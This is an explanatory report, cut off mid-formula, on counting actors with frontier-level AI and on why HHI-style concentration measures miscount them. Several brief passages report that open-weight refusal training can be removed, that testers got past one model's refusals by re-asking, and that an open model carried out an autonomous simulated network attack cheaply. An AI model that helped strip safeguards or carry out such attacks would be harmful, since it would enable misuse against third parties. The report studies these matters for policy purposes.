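# Counting the actors capable of frontier-level AI, and why concentration measures mislead

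## What it means for an actor to have frontier-level AI

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Legislators who write rules for these models and forecasters who try to predict their effects need to know how many organisations, states or groups have them. Well-informed people give very different numbers. Some say a handful of laboratories, as does *Leading AI companies*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Some count every organisation that trains a large model of its own and get dozens. Others say that anyone with a good enough server has frontier-level AI, or something close to it, because very capable models are free to download. All three answers are right, but about different abilities. A handful of laboratories can build the best model in the world, dozens of developers can build a good one, and the owner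 of a server can run one that somebody else built.

### Training, inference and compute

A language model is a program that turns text into more text using a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model in two stages, which Kaplan (2026) describes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to good results. This second stage produces much of the model's skill at science problems and code, as well as its manner as an assistant. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, on much less material, to change how it behaves. Inference means running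 the model, which takes in text and produces an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the amount of arithmetic it took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. Laws in the EU and some US states use such figures to define "frontier model", a term that *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) calls "a moving label".

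Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's advertised rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion a second. At that rate, one H100 would take about 1,600 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would take about 58 days. Real training would take considerably longer because it never keeps chips at their advertised speed. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million.

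Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The difference comes from how much text the model has to process. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. (Active parameters are those used in a given step; many models use only a fraction at a time.) Pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for a large model, therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing 90 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer wants it finished within months. Someone who runs the model may want only a few million tokens a day.

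The operator cannot cut back on memory, because all the weights have to sit in the chips' fast memory at once. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so twelve would barely hold the weights. A user's report on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes a working installation on sixteen. It produced about 17 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second across 54 simultaneous requests, or about 12.7 million a day. *Kimi-K3* (2026), the instructions for running the model with the widely used program vLLM, lists eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips as the minimum. The H100-equivalent is also misleading about memory, since it counts only arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that accounts for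 memory and the links between chips.

### Open and closed models

Outsiders can run a model themselves only if they can get its weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the usual definitions. A closed model's parameters stay private, and others can use the model only through interfaces that the developer controls. An open-weight model's parameters are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can monitor for misuse, fix its safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up those options. Moonshot AI published K3's weights on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

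### Four abilities

Having frontier-level AI can mean being able to train a model from scratch, modify an existing one, run a copy, or use one through someone else's service. These abilities differ in cost, from billions of dollars for training to the price of a subscription for using a service, and in who can take them away.

Training from scratch requires thousands of chips, the money to buy or rent them, and staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the staff's work into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the run) and research. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, according to figures Epoch AI uses, though those sums also covered inference. A developer who aims below the frontier can spend far less. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model for the South Korean government's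 "sovereign AI" project. The model's designers planned for 512 Nvidia B200 chips over about 70 days. Even at the chips' advertised speed, that comes to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of 10^26. The owner of the chips, or a government that controls their sale, can end a developer's ability to train new models but can't undo a training run that has already finished.

Modifying a model takes its weights, far fewer chips than training one from scratch, and a few people who know how to fine-tune. They might specialise the model or remove its refusals. According to AISI, anyone who holds the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model decline harmful requests. Some developers publish much more than weights. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) release covers six models and includes the data, the code and 380 checkpoints (snapshots from successive stages of training), so a modifier can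 restart partway through training. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also add capability. Nobody can take open weights back from those who have them, but the developer of a closed model decides whether customers may fine-tune it.

To run a copy, an operator needs the weights, enough chips to hold them, and much less expertise than training the model takes. The cost depends on the model and the number of users. The smallest K2-Horizon model is a 2.2-gigabyte file that would fit on a phone, but it is not frontier-level. For K3, Moonshot AI advises 64 or more accelerators, and the Chinese blogger 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, put the price of that hardware at about 17 million yuan, roughly 2.4 million dollars. A small group could manage with the sixteen chips described in the Hugging Face report, and could rent them. If a cloud company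 cuts off a tenant, the tenant can take the same files to another provider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues similarly that the cost of renting chips limited the price of R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, and that no single vendor could set that price.

Companies that make closed models also hold copies of the weights, and a thief who obtained a copy could run it. Barnett notes that ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved snapshots. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

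Using a model through a service requires an account and payment; K3 costs 15 dollars per million output tokens. Many firms that the public thinks of as AI companies work this way, and Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* distinguishes those that build products on other companies' models, such as Perplexity, from developers. The host can end this access at once. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, reported in July that governments also increasingly seek a say in who may use frontier systems and which capabilities should stay restricted.

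### Actors and independence

For counting purposes, an actor is an organisation, state or group that can decide by itself to train, modify or run a system. A customer does not qualify just by having an account, because the host runs the system. An actor is independent if no other actor on the same list can end its access.

Much depends on what "the same list" means. Any list would include OpenAI and Anthropic, yet cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that the two companies use, as Epoch AI points out. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which has its own frontier laboratory, and since 2026 from SpaceX, which also has one. Either supplier could take away part of Anthropic's capacity but not all of it, because Amazon supplies a large share. Anthropic therefore still passes the test, though less comfortably than Google does.

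A government can forbid a company on its territory to train or release a model, so a list that included both the US government and American laboratories would have to treat all of the laboratories as dependent on the government. Adding companies to the states that govern them counts some capability twice.

### Which ability matters depends on the harm

A dangerous capability is an ability, such as autonomous cyberattack or help with biological weapons, that could cause large-scale harm. Malicious users are one source of that harm, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also includes misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend, and ordinary failures.

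Developers set their own thresholds for such capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one for cyber operations, which a model meets if its help would let a "moderately skilled actor" find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The threshold covers only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Read literally, this means that once a capable open model is public, the next model with the same ability falls below the threshold because it adds nothing, although more people than ever can now carry out such attacks. A count of capable actors therefore needs a threshold that doesn't change with what is publicly available.

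AISI tests how well models can carry out a cyberattack autonomously on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and a full-length run cost an estimated 46 dollars. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not carry over directly to a well-guarded target. Still, a criminal group that wants this level of help needs only a running copy of the model, not a training cluster. It may not need to modify the model either, because safeguards barely hindered AISI's testers, who got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again. A more capable closed model would help the group more, but only until the developer noticed and shut the account. An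 estimate of misuse therefore has to count the actors who can run a sufficiently capable copy.

Suppose instead that the worry is a race, in which rival companies or governments each build stronger attack models for fear that the other will. A thousand groups with copies of GLM-5.2 add little to that race, because using a model to break into networks does not produce a stronger model. The racers are the few who can train models, so an agreement to slow down has to bind them. But groups that only run copies matter more to the race as models become able to do more AI research on their own. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in training methods through inference alone, so his category of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes those that could substantially help to build a harmful system and those that somebody could modify into one.

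Forecasters want to know how many actors have frontier-level AI because many predictions about AI policy depend on it. Anyone who predicts that the US and China could enforce a joint limit on AI development is assuming that few others can do what the limit forbids, and Barnett expects coordination to get harder as development spreads, since there would be more parties to satisfy. A forecast of misuse needs a different count, of people whom most current rules do not reach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that capability and compute thresholds guide developers but barely address who downstream may obtain the capability. The number could also change a lot. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, considers the market's structure unsettled and sketches futures that range from many companies catching up with the frontier to only Big Tech remaining there. Published projections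 tend to count models rather than actors. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, but one developer can release several models, and thousands of actors can run the same one.

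## Concentration measures and what they report about AI

Economists usually describe how crowded an industry is with a concentration measure, a single number calculated from the firms' market shares. These measures are an obvious way to estimate how many companies matter in AI, because regulators already use them and anyone with a list of shares can calculate them quickly.

### Three formulas

The simplest measure is the k-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of the k largest firms. With s₁ as the share of the largest firm, s₂ as the share of the next, and so on:

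CRₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Analysts mostly quote it for the top three or four firms. The ratio stays the same however those firms divide their joint share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) does depend on the division, because it squares each firm's share before adding:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here the shares are fractions of 1 and n is the number of firms. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms scores close to zero. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to Hirschman, who used the sum of squares in 1945, before Herfindahl. In 1969 the economist Morris Adelman added a way to read the result. The numbers-equivalent is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score:

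N = 10,000 ÷ HHI

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to an HHI of 2,600, and the numbers-equivalent is 3.8. If one firm instead had 70 per cent and the others 10 each, the four-firm ratio would still be 100 per cent, but the HHI would double to 5,200 and the numbers-equivalent would fall to 1.9. An earlier edition of the US merger guidelines, *Concentration and Market Shares*, justified the extra weight on large firms by their greater importance in competition.

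### What regulators use the index for

American competition agencies use the HHI to screen mergers between competitors. When two firms with shares of a and b per cent merge, the index rises by 2ab, so merging the two smaller firms in the Justice Department's example would add 800 points. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can rebut this presumption. The agencies worry that customers lose a substantial competitor and that the remaining firms may find it easier to coordinate.

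A score of 1,800 corresponds to 5.6 equal firms. That threshold dates from 1982, but the agencies raised it to 2,500, or four equal firms, in 2010. They also required a rise of more than 200 points, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. The 2023 guidelines restored the older, stricter figures. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which issues the guidelines jointly with the Justice Department, confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect.

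A high concentration score is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers. The score also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, whom Akimitsu also cites, report that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally.

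The agencies do not always use the index. Their guideline allows them to count significant competitors instead. It recommends this when shares are hard to measure, as they often are in AI, or when a wide gap separates the main competitors from smaller rivals.

### The AI supply chain on one scale

In August 2026 Akimitsu used the HHI to compare concentration across the layers of the AI supply chain, from the models down to the minerals in the chips. Akimitsu argues that public debate about AI concentration has focused on the models, which are the least concentrated layer. The table gives the main figures for companies and the numbers-equivalent for each.

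| Layer | What the shares measure | HHI | Numbers-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Model usage | Activity on one routing platform, July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' market shares, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Leading supplier's market share, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
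| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Sole supplier | 10,000 | 1 |

The figure for releases comes from Epoch AI's records, which list 164 "frontier" models for 2025. The word is used very loosely, since that many models can't all have been at the frontier in one year. A developer's share is its portion of the releases, so a company that publishes ten modest models has ten times the share of a company that publishes one outstanding model.

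The usage figure of 8.7 comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19 per cent of the activity there and no other reached 16 per cent. Akimitsu acknowledges that this is a snapshot of one platform. It omits requests that go straight to a developer, through its own app or under a direct contract. People who choose a router presumably want to switch between models, and they may be more willing than most customers to try cheap ones. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity that month. If people who deal directly with a developer mostly use a few big American services, 8.7 is too high for the whole market.

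The cloud infrastructure shares are revenue shares from Synergy Research Group. Akimitsu uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity, so the 7.1 is not a count of companies with enough chips to train a model.

The hardware figures are easier to interpret. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The largest has about 57 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research, and a split of 57, 22 and 21 gives a score of 4,174, equivalent to 2.4 suppliers of equal size. Advanced packaging joins memory and processor into a working chip. TrendForce estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does 90 per cent of this work, a share that alone adds 8,100 to the score. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, so the score is 10,000 by definition.

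Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips but reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of them. That share alone adds 7,396 points to the index, so the numbers-equivalent can't be higher than 1.4. Gallium production scores 9,804, with China holding 99 per cent, but that score is based on the shares of countries rather than firms.

Market data often list the larger firms and lump the rest together. Akimitsu includes this remainder in the market total but does not square it, which treats it as countless tiny firms. The published HHI is therefore a lower bound, and the numbers-equivalent is an upper bound. The effect is small in packaging, where the HHI would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 if a single rival did the other 10 per cent of the work. It could be larger for usage. If a fifth of OpenRouter's activity were in the remainder and two companies shared it equally, the HHI would rise to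 1,350 and the numbers-equivalent would fall from 8.7 to 7.4.

Small firms add little to the index even when the data include them. The three largest cloud companies hold 63 per cent of the cloud market, and the squares of their shares sum to at least 1,323 however it is divided among them. All the other firms, with 37 per cent of the revenue, therefore contribute at most 87 of the 1,410 points.

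### Companies or countries

Concentration is much higher when Akimitsu groups the same releases by the developer's nationality. The index for countries rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to going from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. The index for companies stayed near 500. Releases were spread over many developers, but most of those developers were American or Chinese.

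The latest value, which Akimitsu calls provisional, is shaky because it covers only 23 models, released up to July. If each model belongs to one country, the index can equal 5,539 only if three countries released 16, 6 and 1 models. One more release from the country in second place would have lowered the index to about 5,310.

The last full year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models and American organisations released 68. Those two shares give about 4,040 points, and the other 17 models could add no more than 107, so the total is equivalent to about 2.4 or 2.5 countries with equal shares. Concentration by country has clearly increased since 2023, but the evidence that it has passed the level of two equal countries is weak.

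Akimitsu concludes that competition between companies is a matter for antitrust authorities and concentration by country is a matter for statecraft. Anyone estimating the number of actors also has to choose first whether to count companies or countries.

### A falling index with an outdated label

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, follows the market for running language models over three years. The paper is mainly about prices, but it includes an HHI series:

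| Quarter | HHI | Numbers-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| Early 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| Early 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Over the whole period, the four-firm ratio fell from about 95 to 81 per cent. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. OpenAI's loss of share accounts for the whole decline in the index. Its squared share fell by 3,069 points, from 4,225 in 2023 to 1,156 in 2026, but the index fell by only 2,472 because the other companies' combined contribution rose.

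It is less clear whether these are shares of revenue, users or amounts of text. Du's data consist of OpenRouter's price list for 318 models, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 historical prices collected by hand. None of these sources contains sales volumes. Du acknowledges in the limitations section that the market shares are estimated from proxies, but does not identify the proxies. The shares are arithmetically consistent, and a large fall in OpenAI's share after 2023 is plausible, but the exact values deserve little weight.

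Comparing Du with Akimitsu gives another reason for caution. Du puts OpenAI's share at 34 per cent in early 2026, but a few months later no company on OpenRouter had more than 19 per cent. A real change in the market over those months is unlikely to explain the gap between the two indices, 2,086 and about 1,150. The two papers probably measured different things.

Du classes the market as "moderately concentrated" from early 2025 on, based on the 2010 U.S. merger guidelines, which set that band at 1,500 to 2,500. The U.S. Department of Justice now sets it at 1,000 to 1,800, so every value in the series counts as highly concentrated. Du infers from the decline that the market is correcting itself and that intervention has become less urgent. The decline lends this some support, but at the end of the series the market was still in the range where American agencies become suspicious of mergers.

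### Why economists expected concentration

The economics of training seemed to make a falling index unlikely. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several can. The developer pays a large fixed cost for training before it serves anyone, and each additional answer costs little. Its average cost falls as it gains customers, so a newcomer needs many customers before it can match the leader's prices. One general model can also serve many industries with small adjustments, and training several such models for the same tasks duplicates the expense.

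But they predicted intense competition behind the frontier, where training costs less and suitable engineers are easier to find.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revised version of the argument, Korinek and Vipra (2024) put more stress on how fast the fixed cost was growing. They cited estimates that spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year. For example, if developers together earn 5 billion dollars a year above their running costs, and staying competitive costs each of them 1 billion, five can break even. If that cost triples the next year and earnings don't grow, only one can. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra left open whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

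They also considered whether the market might tip, as search engines and social networks did, leaving one or a few firms dominant after years of costly rivalry. They found the case mixed. People gain little directly when others use the same chatbot, so network effects are weaker than they were for social networks. But customers tend to stay with what they know, and a laboratory with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, which could widen its lead.

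Their market shares for the end of 2023, measured by spending, show how much depends on who counts as one firm. OpenAI had 39 per cent, Microsoft 30 and Google DeepMind 7. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. If the two count separately, these three shares give an HHI of 2,470 and a numbers-equivalent of 4.0. If they count as one, the HHI is 4,810 and the numbers-equivalent 2.1. (Both calculations leave the remaining 24 per cent unsquared, as Akimitsu would.)

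GPT-4's lead did not last. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra themselves described the competition as fierce, with 16 laboratories having surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had entered the top three on a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding, and many observers thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, counts 47 developers of language models, up from 9 in January 2024. It also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier" of models that offer the best performance available at their price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and a typical stay lasted only a few months. A cheap model can be on this frontier, so the eight developers do not necessarily make the most capable models. Adjusted for quality, the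 price of using language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

Vipra and Korinek were right about competition behind the frontier. But a natural monopoly has not emerged at the frontier, probably because the market and investors' hopes for it grew fast enough to fund several expensive developers at once. Vipra and Korinek allowed for this offsetting force, which could weaken. The OECD still calls the model market "highly oligopolistic" and expects the risks to competition to intensify, partly because chips, cloud services and skilled staff are concentrated in a few firms. The five largest American technology firms spent 400 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, and the brief cites a forecast of 660 billion for 2026.

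The number of "effective" firms in the AI industry ranges from one, for lithography machines, to 20, for model releases, depending on the layer and the kind of share measured. The count also varies within the model layer, where releases give 20 equal firms, OpenRouter's traffic gives 8.7, and Du's unspecified shares give 4.8.

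## Why a concentration figure does not count capable actors

In a merger review, a numbers-equivalent of 3 can be read roughly as "three firms matter", because the agency wants to know whether customers have comparable suppliers to turn to. As a count of the actors who could misuse a model, or break an agreement about models, the same reading can be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

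### Fifty newcomers worth half a point

Suppose three firms hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a market. The HHI is 3,450, or 2.9 equal firms. Then fifty newcomers arrive with 0.1 per cent each. Together they take 5 per cent, and if the original three lose ground in proportion, they keep 38, 33.25 and 23.75 per cent. The new score is:

38² + 33.25² + 23.75² + 50 × 0.1² = 3,113.6 + 0.5 ≈ 3,114

The score is equivalent to that of 3.2 equal firms. The fifty newcomers together add half a point to it, and the rest of the change comes from the large firms' smaller shares. The score would be practically the same if five hundred or five million newcomers had divided the 5 per cent. But if a 0.1 per cent share is enough for the capability in question, the number of capable actors has risen from 3 to 53.

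Competition agencies have good reason to square the shares. If two of the newcomers merged, the index would rise by 0.02 points, and hardly any customer would notice. But an attacker doesn't need a large market share. The full-length cyberattack that AISI ran with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated 46 dollars, so a criminal group could repeat it many times on a budget too small to show up in any market survey.

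Counting the firms in the market data instead of squaring their shares would help only a little, because the data would probably group the fifty into the remainder without naming them.

### What market shares leave out

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other models. Concentration measures are calculated from shares, so they don't change when every actor grows at the same rate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An actor with a steady 0.1 per cent of that total would have gone from about 5,200 H100-equivalents to about 17,100 in a year. A laboratory that only doubled its chips over the same year would have lost about two-fifths of its share, yet it could train a larger model than before.

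Revenue shares also leave out free models. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta's Llama models do not appear in the spending figures for the end of 2023 because Meta gave them away. By September 2024, Meta's best model ranked fifth among the laboratories' best models, but a revenue-based index would still have put Llama at zero. Usage shares have a similar gap, because OpenRouter can count only the requests that pass through it, and someone who runs a downloaded model on a private server sends it none. The data therefore disproportionately miss actors whom no developer or host can monitor.

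Shares of computing power depend on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Cloud companies own most AI chips and rent many of them out, so Epoch AI separately estimates the computing power that developers rent or use. OpenAI would have a share close to zero in a table of chip owners, because its cloud partners own virtually all the capacity it uses.

Company ownership can also mislead about who is capable. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own large models, and paid 650 million dollars for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and mention similar ones by Amazon and Google. Inflection remained a company, so a register of firms would not have changed, even though most of the people who knew how to train its models had left.

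Finally, current shares are a poor guide to who could enter. Korinek and Vipra take xAI's quick rise into the top three as evidence that the frontier is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. In late 2025, 33 forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave about a 45 per cent chance that two or three new laboratories would become leading ones before 2030 and within two years of their founding, and a 41 per cent chance that none or one would.

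Some possible entrants have no market share. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects no product launch from Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory of about 50 people. Its median date for SSI to reach the frontier is April 2031, with a range starting in November 2027. Outsiders would probably learn that SSI had reached the frontier from leaks and expert judgement, long before any evidence appeared in sales figures. Because the median date is more than four years away, SSI belongs in a forecast of how long today's count will hold, but not in the count itself.

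### Many firms behind one supplier

Most of the errors so far make the number of capable actors look too small, although a register that still lists Inflection makes it look too large. A low index can also make actors look more independent than they are. Suppose twenty laboratories each have 5 per cent of the market, so the HHI is 500 and the numbers-equivalent is 20. If one government could ban all twenty from training models, or one company made all their chips, a single decision could stop most of them from building larger models.

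The AI industry resembles this example because it has many developers, but most are American or Chinese. Further up the supply chain, TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Twenty developers that all depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan are twenty separate actors only while those factories keep delivering chips.

Dependence on a chip supplier matters more for some abilities than for others. A laboratory that lost its supplier could still run and modify its existing models on the chips it owned, but it would fall behind in training as rivals installed newer chips, unless they had lost the same supplier. A discount for dependence that suits a count of actors who train models would therefore be too large for a count of actors who run copies.

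The best argument for keeping concentration measures is that they are good at finding this kind of dependence. Akimitsu treats an index as informative when the analyst defines the market around a product that buyers cannot easily replace. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography meets that condition because a chipmaker who cannot buy ASML's machines has no other supplier. "AI models" is a much looser category, in which many customers could change supplier within a day.

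Akimitsu also works out what kind of threat a concentrated supplier poses. A small rise in an input's price raises the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up, say, a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10 per cent rise in its price would add only 0.01 per cent. But a manufacturer who cannot get gallium at all cannot make the chip at any price. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. An index of 9,804 for gallium production is a fair warning of such restrictions. A government can use it to see where one decision could reduce the number of capable actors, but not to work out how many there are.

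Economists have long warned against inferring too much from concentration measures, and Akimitsu cites two collections of articles from 2019 in which several did so. Steven Berry and colleagues objected to inferring market power directly from concentration, which economists had already discredited, and wanted each industry studied on its own. Carl Shapiro added that a broad or national figure may not correspond to any market that an antitrust authority would recognise. If a high HHI does not establish market power, which it is meant to help detect, it can hardly establish how many groups could run a dangerous model.

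Korinek and Vipra warn that control of very advanced AI systems could bring an unprecedented accumulation of economic and political power. Large market shares are what matter for this worry. An actor with a thousandth of the market poses little threat of this kind, so squaring the shares gives it about the right weight. But small actors need to count in full when the concern is misuse or an agreement that a single defector could ruin.

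### Two counts of capable actors

The alternative is to choose a level of capability and count the actors that have reached it. The level can stay fixed or rise with the best model, and the two choices give very different counts.

A fixed-bar count is the number of actors at or above a capability level that does not move. A moving-frontier count is the number within a stated distance of the current best model. With cᵢ(t) for the best capability that actor i has at time t:

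Fixed-bar count: F(t) = number of actors with cᵢ(t) ≥ B

Moving-frontier count: M(t) = number of actors with cᵢ(t) ≥ C(t) − d

Here B is the fixed bar, C(t) is the capability of the best model at time t, and d is the permitted distance.

In a hypothetical field of ten developers, all improve at the same speed, so each stays a fixed number of months behind the leader: 0, 2, 4, 8, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48. The bar is the leader's present level, and the moving-frontier count includes anyone within six months of the leader.

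| Years after setting the bar | Fixed-bar count | Moving-frontier count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |

No developer in this example catches up with another, but the fixed-bar count still rises from one to ten because each developer eventually passes the level the leader had reached earlier. This count rarely falls, since an actor with a capable model can keep it. The moving-frontier count changes only if developers gain on the leader or fall further behind.

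In practice, followers also have an easier time than the leader did. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and cites an estimate that the computing to train it cost at least 4.6 million dollars. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) uses the term "access effect" for the way better algorithms and cheaper hardware let more actors reproduce a given capability over time.

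The leader gets the same savings, however, and can spend them on a better model, so cheaper training does not necessarily bring more actors to the frontier. This is also why *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* considers rules aimed at relative performance more feasible in the long run than rules with a fixed capability level, which would cover ever smaller actors, perhaps individual citizens one day. But a rule tied to the frontier stops covering a model once enough better ones exist, even if the older model is as dangerous as before.

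Forecasts of model numbers show the same divergence. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected how many models developers would release above fixed thresholds of training compute, and how many within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. When the paper was written, in April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. The median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. The median forecast for models near the largest run stayed at 14 to 16 a year.

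Their data for 2023 show why the second number is so stable. The largest training run that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. All the runs within a factor of ten of it, including Gemini Ultra itself, took about 1.22 × 10^26 in total. That leaves 7.2 × 10^25 for the others, each of which took between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25, so there must have been at least 2 of them and at most 14. If every developer had used ten times as much compute, all these FLOP figures would have been ten times larger and the limits would still have been 2 and 14. The number of runs near the frontier therefore depends on how developers divide the world's training compute, and hardly at all on how much of it there is.

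The number of models above a fixed threshold does depend on total compute. In the historical data that Kumar and Manning extrapolate, each tenfold range of model sizes gets roughly ten times as much compute as the range below it, so each range contains about the same number of models. As the largest run grows, more of these ranges lie entirely above the threshold, and each year adds more qualifying models than the year before.

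Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method. Its median scenario has 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 that year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. The second count is very uncertain, ranging from 3 in the conservative scenario to 56 in the aggressive one. If a few developers came to dominate spending, the second count would shrink while the first kept rising.

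These projections cover models and compute, which are only proxies for actors and capability. Each developer releases several models, and Anthropic disclosed that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so a model can be among the best in the world without exceeding that threshold. A threshold based on tested performance is better for counting capable actors.

### From one laboratory to sixteen

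The best-documented bar of this kind is the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra measured other models against it with a public leaderboard, then called LMSYS and now Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score like a chess rating. A model that is Δ points ahead of another should win a share of their contests equal to:

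P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

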